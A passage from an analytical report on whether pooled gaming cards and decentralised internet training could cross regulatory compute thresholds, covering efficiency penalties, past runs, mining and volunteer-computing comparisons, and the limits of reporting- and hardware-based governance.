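These percentages look harmless, but prediction error falls so slowly with compute that a 1% difference is expensive. Epoch AI infers from the results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a run needs 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. If every eightfold increase in copies costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for M copies is

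Penalty = 1.5^(log M / log 8) ≈ M^0.195

For 10,000 copies, this gives the factor of six used in the earlier estimate of 67,000 cards. But a 24 GB card can't hold a copy of a 290-billion-parameter model. At 190 cards per copy, the pool has about 58 copies, which reduces the penalty to a factor of 2.2.

Other readings of the same data give different estimates of the penalty. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which the error is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of copies. N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118 to cancel the error added by more copies. Compute grows with the square of N, because a larger model is also trained on more text, so the penalty is M^0.236, or 1.6 for eight copies and 2.6 for 58.

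However, this formula gives the same penalty for every model size, while the table shows that larger models lose less. At 2.4 billion parameters, the 1.1% gap for eight copies corresponds to about 25% more compute. Extending that result to 58 copies gives a penalty of about 1.5. The gap may not keep shrinking as models grow, since with four copies it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion.

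A factor of 2.2 is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but the base case is far outside the tested range. It has seven times as many copies as the largest test, and its model is 120 times as large as any that Charles and colleagues trained with eight copies. They also synchronised every 30 steps without heavy compression. Home connections would need smaller updates and longer gaps between synchronisations, both of which can lower quality further, though they found that longer gaps did less harm to larger models.

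The penalty also makes it harder to choose how many homes should share a copy. Using 40 homes per copy instead of 190 gives the cards more work between transfers, but it splits the pool into about 280 copies, which raises the penalty from 2.2 to 3 under Epoch AI's rule.

### Crossing a threshold and matching a model

The base-case pool crosses the European threshold whatever the penalty, but with a penalty of 2.2, its training is equivalent to only about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre. To match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in a data centre, the pool would have to train for about 400 days, and better methods would be available by then.

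It could add more cards instead, but they would form more copies of the model, which increases the penalty. The extra compute would also suit a larger model, with more cards per copy. The table accounts for both effects, using Epoch AI's rule and the speed from the base case.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Copies in the base-case pool | Penalty | Centralised-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Cards to cross the threshold | Cards to match a data-centre run |
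|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 5 or 6 | 1.4 | 7 × 10^22 | 110 | 160 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 1.8 | 6 × 10^23 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| 10^25 | 58 | 2.2 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 11,100 | 27,000 |
| 10^26 | 182 | 2.8 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 111,000 | 340,000 |

The penalty is smallest at the lower thresholds, where a pool needs only a few copies. At 10^23 FLOP, the number of copies, at least, is within the range that Charles and colleagues tested. At 10^26 FLOP, matching a data centre would take three times as many cards as crossing the threshold.

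### Mixed, missing and dishonest machines

The counts above assume 35% utilisation, which a pool of strangers' machines may not reach. At the 24% that Avraham and colleagues measured, crossing 10^25 FLOP would take about 16,000 cards, and matching a data-centre run about 42,000. Long argues that low utilisation matters less when people lend cards they already own, since the owners can use them for other things at the same time. That is a good argument about cost, but lower utilisation still means the organiser has to find more cards.

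Mixed hardware causes some of the loss. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so the organiser has to balance the stages and keep some machines in reserve. In Pluralis's system, faster machines receive more pieces of text. A one-billion-parameter test model still learned normally when some machines did ten times as much work as others.

Contributors also came and went during the Pluralis-8B run, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times, though the overall speed stayed mostly steady. A new machine spent its first 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before its work counted in full. Catching up used at most about a tenth of the contributors' total time. The 24% utilisation probably already includes this loss, because it compares the work done with the rated speed of all participating cards.

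Missing machines affect quality when they disrupt the averaging between copies. In another test with a one-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues made machines fail on purpose. Learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round of averaging, and it recovered once the faulty ones were gone. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which copies don't wait for each other, and reports results comparable to ordinary training even with continual hardware failures.

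The loss from dishonest participants is harder to estimate. Someone could send false results to spoil the model, or claim credit for work they didn't do. Pluralis checks that each machine runs unmodified software, gives it a signed credential that expires, and can refuse to renew it. Repeating some of the work on a second machine would be a more direct check. Repeating a tenth of it would take about 10% more cards, and repeating all of it would take twice as many. Epoch AI doesn't expect unreliable machines or a lack of trust to ultimately stop large runs.

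### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is better suited to slow connections because most of the work is generating text. The model writes many answers to each problem, and the machines that generate them don't need to communicate with each other. Each machine needs a recent version of the model and a list of problems, and it sends back text. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 KB, which a home connection can upload in a few milliseconds.

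Sending the model out takes longer. A 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB in 16-bit form, which takes almost two and a half hours to download at 60 Mbps. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines can keep generating text with an older version while the new one downloads. Epoch AI says the version in use is often two to five updates behind.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run to date. More than 800 machines wrote answers to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) thanks 18 contributors by name, so some of them probably ran many machines each. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the parameters, partly because Prime Intellect discarded any group of answers that gave the model nothing to learn from, such as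 a group that all scored the same. The compute used to write the discarded answers still counts towards the 10^25 threshold if the European Commission treats them like other generated training data, for which it includes rejected samples.

Gaming cards are also relatively good at generating tokens. A card has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so its speed usually depends on memory bandwidth, and an RTX 4090 is closer to an H100 in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

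The model still has to fit on the machine that runs it. With no gradients or optimiser state to store, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB in 4-bit form and fits on a single 24 GB card, while a 290-billion-parameter model would need at least seven such cards. The cards also perform fewer operations per second than in pre-training because they spend so much time reading from memory, so a pool would need more card-hours to reach a given threshold this way.

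## How large have real training runs and pooled networks been?

The largest language model trained over the internet, among those with a published token count, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 21 times as much computation, and reaching 10^26 about 210 times as much. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, in which the company Covenant AI trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and a blockchain network called Bittensor rewarded participants for useful work.

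| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Factor to 10^25 | Factor to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 sites at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 21 | 210 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants' machines | 35 | 350 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 170 | 1,700 |
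| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Gaming, professional and data-centre cards | 320 | 3,200 |
| Node0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | – | Perhaps 7 × 10^21 | Volunteers' machines | 1,500 | 15,000 |

The totals for the first two runs come from the formula 6PD. Epoch AI gives the total for INTELLECT-1, and Avraham and colleagues measured the total for Pluralis-8B. The total for Node0, Pluralis's previous public run, is a guess that assumes the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI also lists an earlier Pluralis model with 8 billion parameters, trained with between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but doesn't give its hardware.

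0G Labs (2026), a company with a rival network, disputes Covenant AI's record. In a press release, it claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over links of 1 Gbps (about 17 times a typical home upload speed). It doesn't say how many tokens it used, so the training compute is unknown, but matching Covenant-72B's compute would have taken about 740 billion. 0G Labs began to retrain the model publicly in March 2026 and promised to release the results. No run larger than Covenant-72B's with a published token count seems to have appeared by late 2026.

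More compute didn't always produce a better model. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Consilience scored 24%, no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 33% with a fifth of the compute. Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre with about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 did better on some other tests. It also dates from 2023, so better training data may explain part of Covenant-72B's result. Still, training about 17 copies separately clearly didn't ruin the model.

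Covenant AI's method favours data-centre chips because every site must hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy takes 1.15 TB. Eight B200s can hold that, but a site using RTX 4090s would need at least 48. On average, 16.9 sites contributed to each update. At eight B200s per site, that is about 135 B200s, which have the same combined peak speed as 1,450 RTX 5090s.

### The largest run on gaming cards

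Pluralis split its model between machines, so a card with 24 GB of memory was enough to take part. In the Pluralis-8B run, 55% of the 330 contributors' machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090. By that measure, it is the largest documented run that relied mainly on gaming cards.

By computing speed, gaming cards were a small part of it. Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time. In late May 2026, 32% of the machines connected had an RTX 4090 and 17% had an RTX 5090. Their combined peak speed was

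60 × (0.32 × 165 + 0.17 × 209.5) ≈ 5,300 TFLOP/s

The whole pool had a peak of 39,749 TFLOP/s, so gaming cards provided about 13%. By late June, after many RTX 4090s had left and more RTX 5090s had joined, gaming cards' share was 12%. The rest came from L40S cards, professional workstation cards and Pluralis's own machines. The 24 machines that Pluralis used for the first and last stages averaged 504 TFLOP/s each, more than twice the peak of an RTX 5090.

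If all the machines had run at the same utilisation throughout, the gaming cards would have performed about 4 × 10^21 of the 3.1 × 10^22 operations. The real figure is probably lower, because Pluralis's machines ran alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps and had higher utilisation than the contributors' stages. So even in this run, gaming cards probably performed less than half of the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin to apply.

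An earlier volunteer run was about as small. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a group that took 22 days on consumer hardware to finish a run that would have taken eight V100s (old data-centre chips) over three months. Even at their peak speed of 125 TFLOP/s each, eight V100s perform only about 8 × 10^21 operations in three months.

Pluralis could have found more volunteers. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that tried to join, of which 208 got in, and almost all of the rejected requests came while the run was full. But Pluralis couldn't let everyone in, because copies of a stage are more likely to drift apart when there are more of them. It decided against adding machines to the slowest stage for this reason, although that stage limited the speed of the whole run. Even if all 612 applicants had each brought an RTX 4090, they would have supplied only 6% of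 the 11,100 cards in the base case.

### How long would today's networks take?

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that Templar, the network on which Covenant AI was training its model, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 / (9 × 10^17) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about 130 days

The reported speed, which would make the European threshold easy to reach, is probably about ten times too high. Lidin and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the speed another way. Each site processed 192 texts of 2,048 tokens per inner step and took 30 inner steps per round. A round lasted 20 minutes, plus 70 seconds of communication.

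Tokens per site and round: 192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 11.8 million

Operations per site and round: 6 × 72 × 10^9 × 11.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.1 × 10^18

Speed with 16.9 sites: 16.9 × 5.1 × 10^18 / 1,270 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At this speed, the whole run would take 81 days. At the speed Epoch AI reported, it would have taken six days, which is hard to reconcile with a run that was in progress in December and whose results came out in March. Another Epoch AI comparison supports the lower speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest networks would have to grow 30-fold to match the volunteer project Folding@home, which peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That puts today's largest network at about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

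The higher figure may be a peak speed. About 24 sites were active at a time, including some whose work Covenant AI didn't use. Each site had eight B200s, so their combined peak in 8-bit arithmetic was close to 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The table converts each speed into time, assuming that the pool sustains it without interruption.

| Pool | Speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
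|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, average | 8.9 × 10^15 | 130 days | 36 years | 360 years |
| Covenant-72B, calculated from its rounds | 6.8 × 10^16 | 17 days | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| Base case, 11,100 RTX 4090s | 6.4 × 10^17 | 2 days | 180 days | 4.9 years |
| Templar, as Epoch AI reported it | 9 × 10^17 | 1 day | 130 days | 3.5 years |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | Half a day | 48 days | 1.3 years |

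The base-case pool would be more than nine times as fast as the Covenant-72B run. A network at Templar's reported speed would also need a bigger model to use 10^25 operations well, and a copy of a 290-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on eight B200s.

### Folding@home

Folding@home simulates how proteins move and fold, using volunteers' computers. At its peak during the Covid-19 pandemic, it was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI uses it as a guide to how large a volunteer network could become. Running at its peak speed for 100 days, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training run.

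The comparison is less encouraging per machine. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised training networks, puts the number of machines at 2 million. The average device therefore contributed 1.2 TFLOP/s, about a fiftieth of the useful speed of a base-case RTX 4090. Part of the difference arises because protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, while training can use the much faster tensor cores in recent graphics cards. But most of the 2 million devices must also have been far weaker than a modern gaming card.

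Folding@home could use weak machines because its jobs don't depend on each other. A computer downloads one piece of a simulation, works on it alone and uploads the result. If the computer is slow or disappears, the server can give the job to someone else. By contrast, even in low-communication training, the copies of a model have to combine their changes regularly, because two million devices that never exchanged anything would produce two million small models.

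Some training consists largely of independent jobs. Volunteers helped train Leela Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, by running more than ten million games between versions of it on their computers. Each game is a separate job, as is each answer in reinforcement learning, so a network like Folding@home would be most useful for this kind of work.

Volunteers also pay for their own electricity, which Gensyn thinks limits the size of such projects. Folding@home set its record during a global emergency, and volunteers would have to stay interested in a training run for months.

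### Ethereum mining

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum gave owners of gaming cards a way to earn money with them. Until 15 September 2022, it paid people called miners to run computers that repeatedly guessed the solution to a mathematical puzzle. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), miners mainly used graphics cards, along with some chips made only for mining.

In *Ethereum Emissions*, McDonald (2021) estimated the Ethereum network's electricity use by dividing its total guesses per second, which he knew almost exactly, by the number of guesses that typical hardware makes per unit of energy. He then added the consumption of other computer parts, losses in power supplies and the electricity grid, and data centre overhead. The result was about 23 TWh a year, as much as Massachusetts uses, according to HOLO's *Kyle McDonald's Bottom-Up Estimate of Ethereum Energy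 Use* (2021). CCRI's *The Merge* (2022) gives almost the same figure, 22.9 TWh, for the period just before mining ended.

Gensyn gives a much higher peak of 70 TWh but doesn't explain where it comes from. The lower estimates are a better guide because they agree with each other and McDonald set out his method. They aren't exact, though. McDonald warns that he may have underestimated consumption when the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, was rising, and he assumes data-centre overhead of anywhere from 1% to 20%.

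Ethereum miners' 23 TWh a year is an average of 2.6 GW. That is about 390 times the 6.7 MW the base case needs to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 39 times the 67 MW it needs to reach 10^26. At the base case's 600 watts per machine, 2.6 GW would run 4.4 million cards. Miners often put several cards in one computer and limited the cards' power, so the true number may have been closer to ten million, minus the cards that specialised chips replaced.

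Gensyn mentions "several million GPUs", which is consistent with this and gives a rough idea of how many gaming cards people can bring together. If that means three million, the base case would need 0.4% of them (11,100 cards) to reach 10^25 and 4% (111,000) to reach 10^26. Matching the quality of a data-centre run over the internet would take 27,000 cards (1%) at 10^25 and 340,000 (11%) at 10^26. The miners' cards were slower than RTX 4090s, however. With RTX 3070s, just crossing 10^25 would take 1.5% of the three million, and crossing 10^26 would take 15%.

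On paper, four million RTX 3070s at 35% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in three weeks. But the guesses made in mining were independent, like Folding@home's jobs, so a card could mine about as well on a slow connection as on a fast one. An RTX 3070 also has only 8 GB of memory.

Ethereum is more useful as evidence about incentives. McDonald wrote that he could make a few dollars a day in profit with a single card, even at 24 cents per kWh. Paying each owner in the base-case pool $3 a day on top of electricity would cost $6 million over 180 days. That might not be enough any more, since an RTX 5090 now rents for about $16 a day. The organiser would also need a source of money, whereas Ethereum paid its miners in a currency it created.

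Bittensor pays in the same way but has attracted a different kind of participant. Those who joined the Covenant-72B run used B200s because the run required them. Rewards for AI training attract whichever hardware can do the work most profitably, which for large models is rarely a gaming card.

### A national stockpile

IAPS studied a different kind of pool, in which Chinese organisations stockpile gaming cards and put them in data centres. The United States restricts exports of advanced data-centre chips to China but largely exempts gaming cards. IAPS simulated three scenarios for how many high-end cards a well-funded buyer could acquire by 2035. To estimate how well the cards would work for AI, it reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts on distributed computing.

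| Scenario | How the buyer gets the cards | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much |
| Massive investment | Much larger legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the United States would respond, but useful as an upper limit |
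| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | Better policy and enforcement would cut the number of cards to about a third |

IAPS concludes that the buyer could build a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. That would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. IAPS made this forecast before OpenAI released GPT-5. The stockpile still wouldn't provide enough compute to keep up with the best models, and it would provide at most about a fifth as much as the AI chips IAPS expects China to make itself.

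A stockpile of this size would exceed every requirement in the base case. A million RTX 4090s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 20 days, and 300,000 would take about two months. Since the cards would be in data centres, the buyer could connect them with fast networks and add as much main memory as needed. IAPS also cites news reports of Chinese workshops that already add memory to gaming cards and reshape them to fit servers. It considers the remaining problems, such as driver software and the lack of warranty support, manageable with a lot of engineering work.

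The stockpile would be difficult to hide because a million cards in ordinary computers would draw about 600 MW, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. The buyer in these scenarios is a state or a large company, so the stockpile is a poor model for a group of hobbyists.

The economic case for training on gaming cards has weakened since IAPS studied it. IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre chips. In November 2026, an RTX 5090 cost 3.3 times its list price. If data-centre chip prices had not changed, most of the gaming cards' advantage would be gone. IAPS also expected data-centre chips' lead in training speed to grow from threefold to fivefold by 2035.

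Whether anyone builds the stockpile depends mainly on the alternatives. IAPS expects Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. If China can make enough of these chips and develop good software for them, it has little reason to use gaming cards except in the short term. Smuggled data-centre chips and foreign cloud services would also reduce demand for gaming cards.

### How fast are internet runs growing?

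Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet training runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest runs of any kind have recently grown 5-fold a year, so the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

The most recent runs don't fit the 20-fold trend. In the 15 months between Prime Intellect's report on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant AI's report on Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest documented total grew 8-fold, or about 5-fold a year. At that rate, internet runs would never catch up with the largest runs of any kind, which are growing just as fast. Two runs are weak evidence, and a single large project could change the result. But the earlier growth started from a very small base, since a 600,000-fold increase implies that the internet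 runs of 2020 used 10^18 FLOP or less.

Epoch AI also considered how much compute internet networks could eventually gather, using comparisons that included Folding@home and the world's stock of AI chips. That stock was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Many of the chips may be idle for long periods, but Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to get only a fraction of the total.

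The third is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Their chips can't train AI models, but the same sum would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centres, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Because this comparison is about money, it is a poor guide to what gaming cards could do.

Epoch AI infers from Folding@home and Bitcoin that internet runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute, and that the fast growth could last three to six years. These two estimates are inconsistent. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Three to six years matches growth of 4-fold a year, the rate at which internet runs are gaining on the frontier.

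A bigger problem with the catch-up projection is that growing 20-fold a year for five and a half years would multiply the compute by 14 million, almost 3,000 times Epoch AI's upper limit. Growth would have to slow long before training runs over the internet caught up, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

The thresholds are easier to reach than the frontier because they are fixed, while frontier runs keep growing. If the largest training run over the internet grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. With 5-fold annual growth, it would reach those levels in early 2028 and mid-2029.

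Those dates apply to networks that attract data-centre chips. Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. Runs of its kind would reach 10^25 FLOP in mid-2028 if their compute grew 20-fold a year, or in early 2030 if it grew 5-fold a year. Too few runs have used only gaming cards to establish a trend for them.

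## Which thresholds are exposed to untracked gaming cards?

A group with enough gaming cards can cross a threshold and still produce a far weaker model than regulators had in mind. Whether gaming cards undermine a rule depends on how the rule tracks compute. A law that has developers report their own training compute works much the same whichever chips they use, but a treaty that relies on inspecting registered hardware could miss a pool of gaming cards entirely.

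The table gives a verdict for a farm in one building, sites with eight to a few dozen cards each, and homes with one card each. The constraint that binds first is in brackets.

| Threshold (FLOP) | One farm | Many small sites | Scattered homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Easy (no serious constraint) | Feasible (memory per site) | Feasible with a small model (memory) |
| 10^24 | Feasible for a small company (cost) | Plausible (memory per site) | Possible on paper, with a weak model (memory) |
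| 10^25 | Feasible for a large company or a state (supply of cards) | Unproven (memory per site) | Not at present (upload speed) |
| 10^26 | Feasible for a state (supply of cards) | Very unlikely (number of cards) | No (number of cards) |

### The verdict for each threshold

A farm of 110 RTX 4090s would reach **10^23 FLOP** in the base case's 180 days, as would 14 servers with eight cards each. So would 110 homes with one card each, if each home had the 64 GB of main memory needed to train a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The homes would produce the weakest model, about as good as one from a data-centre run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A model that small wastes about half the compute at this scale, and training 110 separate copies reduces the effective compute by another factor of 2.5, by the rule based on Epoch AI's estimate.

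Many people could therefore cross the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. But gaming cards aren't the main reason, since renting H100s for the same run costs only about $190,000.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above **10^24 FLOP**. A farm would need 1,100 cards to reach that level. The cards would cost about $1.8 million at the RTX 4090's original price, and electricity would cost about $290,000 at industrial rates.

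Small sites could plausibly carry out a 10^24 FLOP training run too. About 140 eight-card servers could each hold a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model and together train it on 5.2 trillion tokens, well below the size of existing training sets. Using such a small model would waste about a third of the compute, and splitting the training across 140 copies would reduce what remains by a factor of 2.6, leaving the equivalent of about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant AI has already trained a model over the internet with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, though on data-centre chips.

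If 1,100 homes each trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, they would need 24 trillion tokens between them, and training sets of that size exist. But the resulting model would only be as good as one trained in a data centre with about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 3% of the compute the homes used. This estimate combines two rough penalties, one of them extrapolated from eight copies to more than a thousand, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

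A farm built to reach 10^25 FLOP needs 11,100 RTX 4090s or 8,800 RTX 5090s, and its main problem is getting hold of them during a shortage. At current prices, such a farm only makes sense for a buyer who can't get data-centre chips.

Each small site would need about 35 cards to hold a 120-billion-parameter model, so there would be about 320 sites, each with its own copy. Covenant AI averaged 17 copies, and controlled comparisons with ordinary training have used at most eight. The efficiency penalties suggest the resulting model would match one trained ordinarily with roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but nobody has tested anything close to 320 copies.

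Homes would run out of training text if each trained a small model, so several homes would have to share each copy of a larger model. Upload speed would then limit training. Compressing the data they send might solve that, but gaming cards in Pluralis's public run performed only about 1/2,500 of 10^25 FLOP.

**10^26 FLOP.** Only a state or a very large company could gather enough cards. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that Folding@home had 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, which did about 94% of its computing. If volunteers contributed that many RTX 4090s and ran them day and night, the cards would perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 180 days. But the cards that volunteers actually contributed averaged about 8 TFLOP/s, a seventh of the base case's useful speed. Kryś and colleagues also warn that speeds in protein simulation don't translate directly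 to AI training.

Even if a volunteer group reached 10^26 FLOP, it would have few legal duties in California and New York, because those states' heavier duties depend on revenue.

### Rules that rely on reporting

Current laws apply to whoever develops or releases a model and rely on them to report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures. A developer could therefore leave out a run on either H100s or gaming cards, and would break the same law in both cases.

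If the developer releases the model, others can often estimate the training compute without knowing anything about the hardware. The formula 6PD uses only the number of parameters (P), which is visible in the model's files, and the number of training tokens (D), which many developers publish.

The method fails when a developer doesn't disclose the number of training tokens, as with 0G Labs' 107-billion-parameter model. A regulator could demand the figure, but an outsider would have to guess it from the model's performance. That guess would be unreliable because some training methods waste so much compute.

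Gaming cards matter more when a developer neither releases the model nor reports it. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, and Ansari considers these records the most immediately available way to monitor compute. The records omit a developer's own H100s as well as gaming cards in a private building.

Reporting would be hardest to enforce if a run had no developer. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, where one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, where a community contributes the hardware and nobody is in charge. A company that owns a gaming-card farm, or many small sites, is easy to hold responsible once someone knows about it. In a fully decentralised run, a regulator would have no obvious party to question and no single place to stop the training. Kryś and colleagues say no training network was fully decentralised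 by 2025, though some aim to be. The internet runs described so far all had a company behind them.

### Rules that rely on hardware

Treaty proposals depend on knowing where the chips are, because governments would suspect each other of cheating and couldn't rely on honest reporting. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: ensuring that monitored facilities follow the rules, that all new chips go to such facilities, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden. It concludes that the first two remain manageable as a treaty lowers its threshold, but the third eventually becomes impossible, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

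Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, but their framework shows why these cards are a problem. If a treaty exempts gaming cards, nobody tracks new ones from the factory or places them in monitored facilities. Enforcement then depends on finding hidden groups of cards, which is the first task to fail. Governments could start tracking new gaming cards, since only a few companies make advanced chips, but couldn't easily track the millions already in people's homes.

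Governance proposals generally don't cover consumer hardware such as gaming cards, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which tests ways to recognise training from a chip's operating data and includes three gaming chips. But the treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably cover a large enough group of gaming cards, because its draft definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it.

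### What one unregistered site could do

Under that treaty, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 96 RTX 4090s by peak speed. The base case gives its output over 180 days:

Useful speed: 96 × 165 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Operations in 180 days: 5.5 × 10^15 × 1.56 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP

The draft treaty is stricter than this calculation suggests. It also limits the chips' combined memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB, which 54 RTX 4090s would exceed. It also allows speed to be measured differently, by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. If inspectors used the RTX 4090's higher peak of 330 TFLOP/s, the limit would be about 48 cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) evidently uses that peak, since it equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s.

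The table shows how long one site would take to reach each of the treaty's limits. The draft has a separate limit for post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the treaty.

| Limit in the draft treaty | 96 cards | 48 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, monitoring begins | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10^23 FLOP, ban on post-training | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10^24 FLOP, ban on all training | 5.7 years | 11 years |

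A single site of gaming cards is fairly unlikely to breach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, because training would take too long. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work, makes the same argument for 16 H100s, though its estimate of 730 days to reach the threshold assumes that they run at peak speed throughout.

The post-training limit is much more exposed. A group that starts with a capable open model doesn't have to repeat the model's pre-training, and reinforcement learning works comparatively well on scattered gaming cards. 10^23 FLOP is also a lot of post-training for a small group. This is probably the limit in the draft where gaming cards could do the most to undermine the treaty's purpose.

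Several sites working together could supply more compute than one, but the draft counts their chips as a single cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. It is hard to find out that the sites are connected. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models data-centre chips and finds that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, but that chip registries combined with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would make it possible to monitor such runs again.

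A registry of gaming cards may not be worthwhile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a treaty covering groups of only tens of AI chips would require verifying that nobody secretly assembles 100 gaming cards. The paper focuses on large-scale computing partly to avoid this kind of intrusion.

### Does it matter if pools stay behind the frontier?

Many of the reassuring claims about training over the internet concern the most advanced models. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised projects to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Ege Erdil, then a researcher there, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model across ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie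 (2025) doubt that anyone will ever use many home computers to train a model that is very powerful by the standards of its time.

The runs so far support all three views. A pool of gaming cards can cross a fixed threshold without matching the compute used for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models of 2025 took about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs over the internet at the time. A pool could use a hundredth as much compute as those models and still exceed 10^24 FLOP.

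This is why Epoch AI can be sceptical about frontier runs and still conclude that decentralised training limits which models regulation can affect, to the extent that enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres. Enforcement of the treaty relies on this, but laws based on reporting mostly don't, at least while a known company runs the training or releases the model.

### Would anyone notice?

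Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about decentralised training are overstated because so few companies own enough chips. They put the number at around a dozen, and governments could simply track what those companies buy. Gaming cards are spread across millions of homes, with a few in each, so the argument doesn't apply to volunteer pools.

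It does apply to large farms. Aarne and Petrie point out that the larger the share of consumer cards one buyer acquires, the more obvious the purchase becomes. They think a treaty could probably exempt consumer cards if governments make some effort to prevent stockpiling and limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters. They also doubt there are enough consumer cards for a stockpile to matter.

That position is reasonable for a treaty concerned with the frontier, but much weaker for a ban at 10^24 FLOP. A purchase of 1,100 cards would be less than 0.04% of the roughly three million that Ethereum miners may have used, and it wouldn't stand out.

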